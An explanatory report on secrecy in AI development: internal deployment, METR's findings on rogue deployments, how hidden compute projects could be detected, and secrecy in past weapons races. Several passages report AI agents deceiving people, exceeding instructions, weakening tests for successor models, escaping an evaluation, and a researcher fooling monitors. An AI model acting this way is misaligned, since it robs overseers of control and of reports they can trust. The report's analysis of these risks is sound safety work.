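*Internal deployment* is the use of a model inside the company that built it, before or without public release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) that testing a model before its public release is inadequate, because the model can do harm while only employees have access to it. Someone might steal the model, or it might misuse its access to the company's computers. Many companies' safety policies at the time focused on testing before public release, which makes sense for most products because the main danger is to the customer.

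In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, another organisation that evaluates AI models, concludes that the most advanced systems will exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies. Apollo Research argues that skilled AI researchers are among the scarcest things a company needs, and that a sufficiently good model can do part of their work. A company might therefore gain more from using its best model to build the next one than from selling access to it. Keeping the model in-house would also keep it away from competitors and outside oversight.

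Two dangers follow from this. The first is loss of control. Suppose a company's model has goals that its developers did not intend, and the company uses it to write training code and prepare data for a successor. The model could pass those goals on, or weaken the tests that would have caught them. The successor would then do a larger share of the work on the next model. Nobody outside the company would see these steps, and staff might check less of the work as it speeds up.

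The other danger is concentration of power. If AI does research faster than people can, a company could gain a large lead over its competitors and over governments without any visible sign, such as a product launch or a burst of hiring. Voters and regulators couldn't object, because they wouldn't know about it.

A reasonable argument for using a model internally for some weeks before release is that employees may discover faults that a formal test would miss, and a company can watch its own staff's use more closely than that of millions of customers. Companies have also changed their practices since 2025. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI describes monitoring that covers everything the model does, including its written reasoning, and an alignment evaluation that a model has to pass before staff can use it. These measures address much of METR's complaint about the timing of tests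 but do less about secrecy, since the company runs the tests and decides what counts as passing.

### What METR found inside four companies

The best independent evidence about internal models comes from METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings.

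METR asked whether AI agents could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents running on its own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one. They could not have hidden a large one from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

METR based its conclusion on evidence about three things, starting with what the agents could do. They could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and at stealth, which a rogue deployment would need.

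METR then considered whether the agents would try. On hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their instructions to finish the task or appear to have finished it. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had taken extreme action to gain long-term power. The motive METR had in mind seems closer to cheating on a task than to planning a takeover, although an agent that cheats can still do a lot of damage if it has enough access.

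Finally, METR tested whether the companies would notice. One of its researchers spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and managed to disable or fool the company's monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors could not see the researcher's notes, whereas a current AI model has to do its difficult reasoning in writing that a monitor can read. METR judged that monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could have read the researcher's reasoning in the same way. This reassurance depends on models continuing to reason in readable text.

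These findings describe the models of early 2026. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the following months. The break-in at Hugging Face, two months after publication, partly fits this expectation, though the agents involved escaped from an evaluation that OpenAI had started.

The report also indicates how much companies normally withhold. METR could state a limit on the risk without its usual caveats only because the companies had shown it models and records that no other outsider could see. Companies have since begun to host outside evaluators for longer periods.

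### What companies leave out of their publications

Companies are secretive about released models too. Researchers at Stanford and other universities measure this with the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives each company one point for each of 100 items it adequately discloses. The items cover what went into the model (such as data, labour and computing power), the model's properties, and what happens once people use it.

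| Edition | Companies scored | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 10 | 37 |
| 2024 | 14 | 58 |
| 2025 | 13 | about 40 |

The rise in 2024 happened partly because the researchers began inviting companies to submit information directly, and some disclosed things they had not published before. The fall in 2025 may also be partly due to changes in method, because the researchers revised the list of items and scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Even so, the leading developers scored poorly, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35, while IBM scored 95. IBM's score suggests that a company can be open and stay in business, although IBM is not competing to build the most capable model.

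Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use the models and with what effects. The index covers only companies' main released models, so a company could score 100 while keeping a much better model to itself.

Research papers have become scarcer as well. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind was holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months and making researchers persuade several colleagues before they could publish. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company publishing the transformer paper today. At the rate of progress in the RAND study, a developer six months behind on methods needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to reach the same performance. When only one company delays its papers, rivals need less extra computing power than this, because they find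 some of the same methods themselves.

OpenAI's mathematical announcements follow a similar pattern. Its account of the Navier–Stokes proof gives the number of agents, how the company grouped them and the messages they sent. It doesn't explain how OpenAI trained the model, which is what a competitor would most like to know.

On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that a model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe particles and forces, has a sound mathematical basis. But it kept the entire 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

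That is a sensible precaution, but it also prevents outsiders, the people most likely to find mistakes, from checking the work. Within a month of OpenAI releasing its Navier–Stokes proof, a team led by Anders Hansen at the University of Cambridge showed that the computer-checked version did not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the computer-checked version does solve the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

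### What governments keep back

As far as anyone can tell, governments hide fewer AI models than companies do, but they hide other things that matter in a race. In December 2025 Reuters reported that China had secretly built a prototype of a machine for making the most advanced chips. Such machines use extreme ultraviolet light to print tiny circuits. Only the Dutch company ASML sells them, and export controls prevent China from buying them.

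According to Reuters' sources, a team that included former ASML engineers finished the prototype in early 2025 in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen. At least one recruit received an identity card in a false name. The machine could produce the right kind of light but had not yet made a working chip. The government was aiming for working chips by 2028, while people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. Because the sources are anonymous, their account is much less certain than a company's announcement about its own model. If the account is accurate, the prototype existed for most of a year before the public heard of it.

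Some government secrecy has more to do with politics at home than with foreign rivals. In October 2024, about 40 researchers took part in an exercise that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology helped run, and found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of AI systems. The institute never published the completed report. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* reports, citing people who spoke to the magazine WIRED, that officials held it back to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. The institute declined to comment, so the motive is not well documented, although the fact that the report went unpublished is.

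A more recent secret concerns encryption. When Anthropic published its lattice papers, NPR reported that fears of a discovery that would make modern cryptography useless had proved unfounded. The attack in the papers would need a quantum computer larger than the Earth. But American officials were also urging a move to post-quantum encryption, which should resist quantum computers. They cited unspecified advances in AI, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*.

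On 3 December Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters of a new and "valid" discovery about algorithms currently in use, but gave no specifics, CNA reported. The British government agreed with the US National Security Agency that recent advances by AI companies did not pose an "immediate and widespread threat". It kept its 2031 target for moving the most important services to post-quantum encryption, but advised organisations to move sooner if they could.

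Hours before Anthropic's papers came out, two Democratic representatives asked for a classified briefing with Anthropic, OpenAI and several government agencies on whether advanced AI could break encryption, according to MeriTalk.

Officials have confirmed that the discovery exists and linked it to AI companies' work, but the rest is inference. Their advice to adopt post-quantum encryption suggests that the weakness lies in the older methods it would replace. The unchanged deadline suggests that nobody can yet exploit the weakness with modest resources on ordinary computers. A government that knew of such an attack might also keep the deadline unchanged to avoid causing panic, but it would be taking a large risk by leaving its most important services exposed until 2031.

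## Could a large AI project be hidden from other countries?

A government probably could not hide a project for long if it needed hundreds of thousands of AI chips in one place. The chips, the electricity and the building would leave traces that other countries could find. The government could much more easily hide what the chips were doing. A smaller project, or one spread over many sites, might escape notice altogether.

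Analysts often measure such projects in *H100-equivalents*, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance. The largest AI data centre known to Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute, is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, with the equivalent of almost 1.5 million H100s. Studies of hidden projects often consider 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for a serious project but no longer for a leading one.

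### Chip purchases

Koopmanschap and Barten point out in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all advanced chips, and only three firms make the fast memory that AI chips need. With so few producers, governments that cooperated could count new chips as they left the factory.

Chips that left the factory years ago are harder to find. Epoch AI has matched 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributes about 1.1 million to China and 3.4 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these too, leaving about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. A real hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, since the missing chips must have many owners.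 But the limit would be too low if companies in the records had secretly resold their chips.

Purchases other than chips could also reveal a project. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using the records of other suppliers, because data centres contain many specialised components.

### What chip smuggling shows

American export controls restrict which AI chips Chinese buyers can get, so smuggling shows in practice how many chips can cross borders unnoticed. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total through the end of 2025 at between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents. Its median of 660,000 would be about a third of all the AI computing power in China.

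Indictments and news investigations provide evidence for nearly 300,000 of these chips. The rest of the total is an estimate of how many went undetected. The top of Epoch AI's range is more than five times the bottom, so outsiders still have only a rough idea of how many chips got through.

Smugglers leave financial and written traces. In one case, the US Department of Justice found that a trader and a company had received more than $50 million in wire transfers from China and falsified shipping papers. In another, Fortune (2026) reported that an alleged smuggler messaged a partner to delete every mention of China, adding that "no one can hold it as evidence against us". Those messages are now in court records.

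Researchers without police powers find much less. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million in total, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. At tens of thousands of dollars a chip, that is perhaps a thousand chips or fewer.

Inspecting the hardware doesn't always help either. The Department of Justice has accused three people of diverting "massive quantities" of AI servers to China. They allegedly placed dummy servers in American warehouses before customs inspections, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. SiliconANGLE's *US government placing trackers in AI server shipments* (2025) reports that American authorities have hidden tracking devices in some shipments.

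The Justice Department's cases are evidence that AI chips have been smuggled, though Nvidia has previously dismissed reports of smuggling as "tall tales" and claimed that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as FDD notes. Nvidia's denials were never strong evidence, because it had a commercial reason to play down smuggling. It also may not have known about the smuggling, since a manufacturer doesn't necessarily know who its customers sell to.

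Smuggling shows that a secret project could obtain chips that the American government doesn't know about, but not that China has such a project. Smugglers want money, and many of their customers may want the chips for ordinary cloud services. Training one large model on smuggled chips would also require somewhere to put them and a lot of electricity.

### Electric power

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the power demand of 100,000 H100s at about 130 megawatts (MW). A data centre's demand also stays high day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less power at night.

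Koopmanschap and Barten note that cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same pattern of power demand as a large AI project. The United States has 137 identified mining sites, with an average capacity of about 75 MW. Foreign analysts would also need the power company's records to see the pattern, and a government hiding a project would not hand them over. It might also generate the electricity itself, since some aircraft carriers have reactors of roughly the right size. High power demand is therefore a reason to look more closely at a site, but only weak evidence that it houses a hidden AI project.

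### Buildings and cooling seen from space

Epoch AI finds data centres through news reports, permits, company announcements and satellite images. Its analysts look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and fans to estimate how much heat the building can get rid of. From this they estimate how much power the computers use, then divide by the power each chip needs to get a rough number of chips.

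In November 2025 the sites Epoch AI had found contained about 15 per cent of the world's AI computing power, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. By September 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covered 86 sites with about 44 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives 46 per cent for 3 December, though the true figure could be from 30 to 79 per cent.

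The other half isn't necessarily hidden. Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, mostly in the United States, so it may not have looked for many of the missing sites yet. It admits that some sites are too obscure to appear in any news report or database, and that data centres below 100 MW could together contain a lot of computing power. Some Amazon buildings can house tens of thousands of AI chips without any obvious cooling equipment outside.

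Epoch AI's power estimates are fairly good for the sites it has found. In two cases it later obtained the true cooling capacity, and its estimates were almost exactly right. In other cases, the model's estimates were between 77 and 118 per cent of a reference value, although the analysts had used some of the same data to adjust the model. Errors can be large when the analysts misidentify the equipment. They once calculated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft data centre in Wisconsin, which was impossible for a building of that size, because they had mistaken one type of cooler for another.

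The number of chips at a site is less certain than its power use. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that one Chinese site uses 221 MW and has the equivalent of 123,000 H100s. Colossus 2 uses 1,246 MW and gets about twice as much computing from each megawatt. The difference probably reflects the chips that Epoch AI believes each site contains, which it often infers from estimates of who owns which chips. If a site contained much better chips than the records suggest, it could have twice the computing power and look the same from space.

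In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists studied what ordinary satellite photographs can show and compared images of two sites with what companies had said about them. At Ajman in the United Arab Emirates, the developer Khazna announced in April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A photograph from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. At xAI's original Colossus site in Memphis, photographs taken from an aeroplane revealed 35 gas turbines by April 2025, although xAI had permits for 15. The company began removing the extra turbines after residents complained.

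A company or government that lies about a known site runs a real risk of exposure. Finding an unknown site is harder, and the FAS cases don't show how often a search would succeed, because both companies had announced their projects. FAS considers satellite photographs much better for following construction than for finding unknown data centres or watching what happens inside finished ones.

Thermal images can show whether a finished data centre is running. SatVu (2025), which sells such images, published one showing heat from the cooling systems and substations of a bitcoin mine in Texas. A data centre training an AI model would also give off a lot of heat, so a thermal image can't show what the computers are working on.

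Outsiders often don't know who is using a data centre. Epoch AI notes that AI companies rent computing power from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and that the arrangement for a particular data centre is often secret. A government could therefore do secret work in a commercial data centre even if the building is visible in satellite images.

### Researchers, defectors and intercepted messages

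People can reveal what the computers are for. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends using spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international inspectors, and estimates that these methods could be ready within a year. Reuters learned from such people about China's secret chipmaking machine, which satellites could not have seen inside its laboratory.

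Tracking researchers is a less reliable way to detect a hidden project than it used to be. When most AI researchers published, outsiders might have noticed if several experts on one subject stopped at once. Leading companies now keep much of their research secret, so a researcher who stops publishing may just have joined one of them. Small projects also employ fewer people who could be missed or might talk.

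Governments already intercept communications, and could focus on those of AI developers, data centres and chip producers. A message about a training run would be much better evidence of the run's purpose than a photograph of the building. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, predicts that AI will make this kind of technical spying cheaper but also flood analysts with disinformation and noise. It concludes that human sources will become more important. Intelligence agencies probably know more about hidden projects than any public study does, but nobody outside the agencies can say how much more.

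### How likely are other countries to notice?

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that data centres with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents (about 10 MW) are mostly detectable if nobody is trying to hide them. This conclusion depends heavily on one test of a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. They think a government actively hiding a site would find it difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out that it would succeed, and they don't give a probability.

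The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed an agreement between the United States and China. *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5 per cent of existing AI chips using customer records and the visibility of large data centres. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the same proposal, say that large data centres contain about 99 per cent of relevant computing power.

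Koopmanschap and Barten expect a million of the world's 20.2 million chips to remain untraced. That is about 5 per cent, more than three times the AI Futures Project's estimate of 1.5 per cent. The estimates differ partly because the AI Futures Project assumes that both governments open their companies' records. Even the lower estimate would leave about 300,000 chips untraced. These are estimates of how much hardware could go missing, but the chance of noticing a particular project depends on how analysts combine the evidence.

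Suppose, using invented numbers, that one of 1,000 large industrial sites in a country hides an AI project. Analysts look for three signals: unusual power demand, deliveries of data-centre parts with no known customer, and AI specialists moving to the area. The hidden project has a 60 per cent chance of producing each signal, compared with 5 per cent for an ordinary site.

Each signal is 12 times as likely at the hidden project as at an ordinary site, so observing one multiplies the odds by 12. The odds that a particular site is the hidden one begin at 1 to 999. After one signal they are 12 to 999, a probability of about 1 per cent. After two they are 144 to 999, or 13 per cent, and after three they are 1,728 to 999, or 63 per cent. The three signals together make this site by far the most likely location, although any one of them alone would have been almost worthless.

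But the hidden project has only a 22 per cent chance of producing all three signals, so analysts who waited for all three would usually miss it. Analysts who can inspect sites do better to act on less evidence.

| Inspectors visit every site with | Chance that they visit the hidden project | Expected number of ordinary sites visited |
|---|---|---|
| At least one signal | 94% | 142 |
| At least two signals | 65% | 7 |
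| All three signals | 22% | 0.1 |

The multiplication works only if the signals are independent, meaning that among sites of the same kind, one signal doesn't make another more likely. High power demand and waste heat are not independent, because an aluminium smelter has both. An analyst who counted them as two separate signals would be too confident.

A government that hides one sign of an AI project may create another. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a country could hide 100,000 H100-equivalents under the sea. Other countries would probably not detect the heat, but the builders would need large pressure vessels, which come from a few known shipyards, and power cables, which perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world can lay. Repairs would also be a problem, since unexpected interruptions occurred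 about once every three hours when Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips. Teague and colleagues think a government would more likely choose a disguised or underground site on land.

### What could countries verify if they cooperated?

The most detailed study of this question is *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford. Harack, Trager and colleagues distinguish methods that a country can use alone, such as satellites and spying, from those that need the other side's help. They think a country working alone can see the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investments in chips and power plants, but can't reliably tell what the computers are doing.

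Harack and colleagues made four deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They assumed that developers can train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and that better algorithms rapidly increase what a given amount of computing power can do. They also assumed that militaries and intelligence agencies use AI for secret work, and that a treaty may have to cover even this work, so inspectors must check it without learning the secrets.

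On these assumptions, they conclude that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules about what happens inside data centres, but probably could after about five years of serious effort. They propose putting special verification hardware in data centres and analysing the results privately in another data centre that both sides have checked. But they expect verification of AI in weapons and other mobile devices to remain limited even after five years.

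Verification hardware in one data centre can't detect another that nobody has declared, so countries would still have to search for hidden sites. This search would be much harder if a project could run in small sites, because finding every large building would no longer be enough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that tries to cover small sites by making members register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues' own organisation, MIRI, later said in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) that the draft had not dealt adequately with the threat of distributed training. Whistleblower programmes and tracking chips from the factory would be more useful here than satellites, because neither depends on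 the size of the building.

### Do cheaper training and secure sites make hiding easier?

Hidden projects may become more common, partly because training a model to a given level takes less computing power over time. If the requirement keeps halving every eight months, a training run that needs 100,000 H100s today will need only 10,000 in about 27 months. Analysts might not notice a project of that size even in good satellite images. *Introducing Plan A* warns that once someone can train a dangerous model on the sort of hardware a university owns, countries will no longer be able to rely on verifiable agreements.

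The same trend helps projects that don't hide. Since mid-2024, the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months. If that continued for 27 months, the largest site would have more than six times today's power capacity, and its owner would have the better algorithms too. A small hidden project could therefore reach today's level of capability but would be a long way behind the leaders.

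A small secret project is a poor way for a government to win a race against rivals that operate openly, but it could still be dangerous. If the danger begins at a fixed level of capability, such as the ability to help design a biological weapon, it matters much less that others are further ahead. An agreement that made everyone else slow down would also give a hidden project time to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that, under its proposed agreement, a country using the missing 1.5 per cent of chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

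A country could also hide a large AI project at an existing military site, where people already expect secrecy, guards and construction work. Webster's *Beijing Military City may be top cover for a covert AGI program* raises this possibility about a huge command complex under construction near Beijing. He found no public evidence of large AI computing facilities there, but adds that the Chinese government would try to conceal any evidence.

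A failed search should still make the theory less likely. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the site contains a secret AI project, and that a thorough search would find one 60 per cent of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. Webster describes his own search as preliminary and non-specialist, so it should lower the estimate by less.

Finally, a government could steal a finished model and skip training, the most visible stage of the work. It would then need only enough chips to run the model, and a small group of users might need very few. Satellites and power records would be almost useless for detecting such a project. The best chance of discovering it would be for the victim to notice the theft, or for someone involved to talk.

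## What did secrecy do in earlier weapons races?

Governments built the first atomic bombs, the first intercontinental missiles and a huge Soviet biological weapons programme in secret. Historians have since interviewed many of the people involved and read papers from both sides, so we can compare what rivals believed at the time with what was true. Rivals were often badly wrong, sometimes overestimating each other and sometimes underestimating each other.

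### Physicists try to hide their work on fission

Fission, the splitting of a uranium nucleus by a neutron, releases energy and more neutrons. If those neutrons split enough other nuclei, they start a chain reaction, which can drive a power station or a bomb. In early 1939 nobody knew whether fission released enough neutrons to do this. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee physicist in New York, wanted scientists to find out privately. He had proposed in 1935 that they share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries.

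In *Scientists with a secret* (1976), Weart reconstructs what happened from letters and interviews. Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, answered Szilard's request for secrecy with "Nuts!" In March 1939 the Columbia physicists found that fission releases neutrons, and Fermi reluctantly agreed to delay publication after Szilard and Edward Teller pressed him. But a group in Paris led by Frédéric Joliot had just published the same finding.

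Szilard's friends then cabled the French with a plan. Physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who had discovered what first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies. Leading British physicists agreed to support the plan, but Joliot refused. He believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and feared losing credit and funding to whoever published first. A mistaken press report had also led him to think that an American laboratory had already announced the key result. An AI developer willing to hold back today would have similar doubts if it could not be sure that its rivals would do the same.

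On 22 April 1939 the journal Nature printed the French group's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons. The true number is about 2.5, but the estimate convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. One of them warned the British government, and three German scientists wrote to their own government. Official research soon began in both countries. Publication helped to start the race, but fission was already public knowledge, and both governments would probably have become interested soon anyway.

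Physicists went on publishing freely for about another year, according to *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the American government's 1945 account of the project. In 1940 Szilard had more success. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it could serve as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish this, but gave way when George Pegram, who oversaw the Columbia group, asked him too.

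Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They relied on heavy water instead and never got enough of it. Weart thinks publishing the American result could have changed the course of the war. That is possible, but the German authorities also chose not to fund an industrial-scale bomb project, and a better moderator might not have changed their minds.

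In the summer of 1940 Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, persuaded American journals to send papers on fission to his committee before printing them. The committee withheld the sensitive ones. The government took no part, and the United States did not enter the war until late the following year. Breit expected to publish the papers eventually, with their original dates, so the scientists would get credit. In March 1946 the editor of the Physical Review sent off a list of 18 withheld letters, along with some articles, for publication (APS News, 2024).

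### What the silence gave away

Readers could see a change in the Physical Review. TIME reported that it was appearing once a month instead of twice because so little new, non-secret research remained.

The Soviet physicist Georgii Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing papers on nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the United States had a secret project. In April 1942 he wrote to Stalin that the Soviet Union urgently needed its own.

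Rudolf Peierls, whose calculations had helped start the British bomb project, reviewed David Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb for The New York Review of Books in 1995. He thought it unclear whether this letter would have made a difference by itself. Stalin's government also held stolen documents, including a British report that a bomb was feasible, which had reached Moscow in October 1941.

Soviet leaders did nothing with the British report at first, according to *David Holloway's Interview* (National Museum of Nuclear Science & History, 2018). German troops were advancing on Moscow, and Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police, thought the spies' information was suspiciously good and might be a trap. Stalin ordered a small project in September 1942, after further intelligence about German work. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific leader, later pleaded with Beria for more support,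 as a letter published by the Wilson Center shows.

Flyorov could tell that the Americans had a bomb project because many physicists had been publishing and then stopped at about the same time. He couldn't tell how to build a bomb or how close the Americans were. Silence from an AI company is much weaker evidence of a breakthrough, because secrecy is now routine.

### The German lead that did not exist

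*The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton 2013), a history of American atomic intelligence, reports that in 1942 American scientists believed Germany was between six months and two years ahead. They had good reasons to worry, because German scientists had discovered fission and Germany had the industry to use it. But the Americans estimated the size of the lead mostly from their own progress. Harold Urey, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, thought it unsafe to assume that the Germans were less efficient than the Americans. He assumed they had a year's head start and concluded that they would have a plant for separating uranium by the summer of 1943.

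Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, hoped to find German nuclear plants by their use of electricity and cooling water, much as analysts now look for data centres. This failed because Germany's existing grid could supply a plant without a conspicuous new power station. Rumours were no more reliable. Szilard thought the Germans might already have achieved a chain reaction, based on a report that a German physicist had given his son, who told a friend of Szilard's in Switzerland, who told Szilard.

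The Americans' own secrecy made it harder to find out more about the German project. The physicists Hans Bethe and Victor Weisskopf considered sending someone to talk to Werner Heisenberg, one of its leading figures, when he visited Zurich. They realised that asking about a bomb would reveal that the Allies were building one, so they proposed kidnapping him instead. The military rejected the idea. In December 1942 Bush admitted that he had "almost no real information", but thought it entirely possible that Germany was six months to a year ahead.

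The Germans had decided against a large bomb project in 1942, around the time American fears were greatest. Holloway cites an estimate that only about 1,000 people worked on the German project. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that it was not making progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, was not convinced, because the British failure to find a German bomb did not prove that there wasn't one.

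Groves sent the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers, to follow the Allied armies through Europe. In November 1944 the team found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind even in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes a later passage by Samuel Goudsmit, the mission's scientific leader, which places the discovery eight months before the first American test.

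The Manhattan Project continued after the discovery that there was no race with Germany. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Los Alamos laboratory once he knew this, but his colleagues stayed. Albert Einstein, who had helped persuade the American government to study fission, said after the war that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail to build one.

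Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) argue in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* that the Manhattan Project put speed before safety partly because of uncertainty about Germany. Their example is Teller, who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and wanted a delay for more calculations and tests. The team showed that this was improbable, but some of them remained worried until after the first test. Fear of Germany explains the haste of 1942 better than it explains the decision to go ahead with that test in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered. By then the United States wanted the bomb for use against Japan, so a project that starts because of a false belief about a rival can continue for other reasons after the belief is gone.

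### The Soviet bomb and the American secrets

American intelligence made the opposite mistake about the Soviet Union, expecting its first bomb later than it came. The 1948 *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* gave mid-1950 as the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 as the most probable. According to the CIA, a report repeated this forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

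The National Security Archive points out that tight Soviet security made accurate estimates difficult. Houghton adds that many American leaders thought Soviet science was backward, and that Groves expected Soviet industry to need at least 20 years to build a bomb. The Americans had little evidence about the German or Soviet projects, so they relied on their opinions of each country's scientists. They overestimated the Germans, whom they admired, and underestimated the Soviets, whom they looked down on. Secrecy can therefore make a rival look weaker as well as stronger, and an American government that knew little about a Chinese AI project could overestimate or underestimate it.

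Soviet leaders had a much better view of the American project. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave them a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Another spy, Theodore Hall, confirmed and added to what Fuchs had told them, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. The first Soviet bomb used the American design. Some estimates cited by the Federation of American Scientists suggest that spies saved the Soviet Union about two years.

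When Truman told Stalin in July 1945 that the United States had a new weapon of unusual power, Stalin already knew about the project, though most American voters did not. Holloway thinks a franker conversation might have made the later rivalry less hostile, although Stalin would still have wanted his own bomb.

The stolen design did not end the American lead at once. Stalin made the bomb his top priority only after Hiroshima, when everyone could see that such weapons worked. The Soviet Union then had to find uranium and build reactors and factories, an effort that involved more than 600,000 people by 1951. Its scientists also had to check the stolen information. Kurchatov could not tell most of them where it came from, so they repeated work the Americans had already done.

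Spies contributed much less to the Soviet hydrogen bomb than to the atomic bomb. The early American ideas that Fuchs had passed on were misleading, and Holloway found no evidence of later leaks. Even so, the Soviet Union tested a bomb with features similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test, compared with a gap of four years for the atomic bomb. The comparison isn't exact, because by the 1950s the Soviet Union had factories and experienced scientists that it had lacked in 1945. But it suggests that the Soviet Union would have built an atomic bomb without spies, only later.

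### Biological weapons and the Sverdlovsk accident

The Soviet Union kept its biological weapons programme secret for much longer. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development and stockpiling of such weapons, but it has no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that officially developed vaccines and other medical products. At its height, the programme employed tens of thousands of people. As Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the programme used "closed cities", which most maps left out and even Soviet citizens could not freely enter.

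The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, but many Soviet scientists believed it was still developing them in secret. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, Soviet biologists said they had put performance before safety partly because the United States might catch up. Anyone working in a disguised laboratory knew how easily a government could break the Biological Weapons Convention. Without inspections, the Americans had no good way to prove they had stopped, so their restraint did little to reassure the Soviets.

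In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Emery-Xu and colleagues give a later date, 1982, and a higher death toll, over 100. The exact toll is uncertain, partly because the security services confiscated hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some Western scientists found the official explanation plausible. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had led the regional Communist Party at the time, admitted the military was responsible. An American-led team then found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the laboratory.

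The cover-up lasted 13 years. During that time, nobody outside the government could press for safer laboratories, and work on the weapons continued. Satellite images could not show for certain what a laboratory was making, because a weapons laboratory can look much like one that makes vaccines. Western governments learned the programme's size mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, a scientist who defected in 1989. If an AI company hid a serious accident with an internal model, other developers would similarly miss the chance to learn from it.

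### The missile gap

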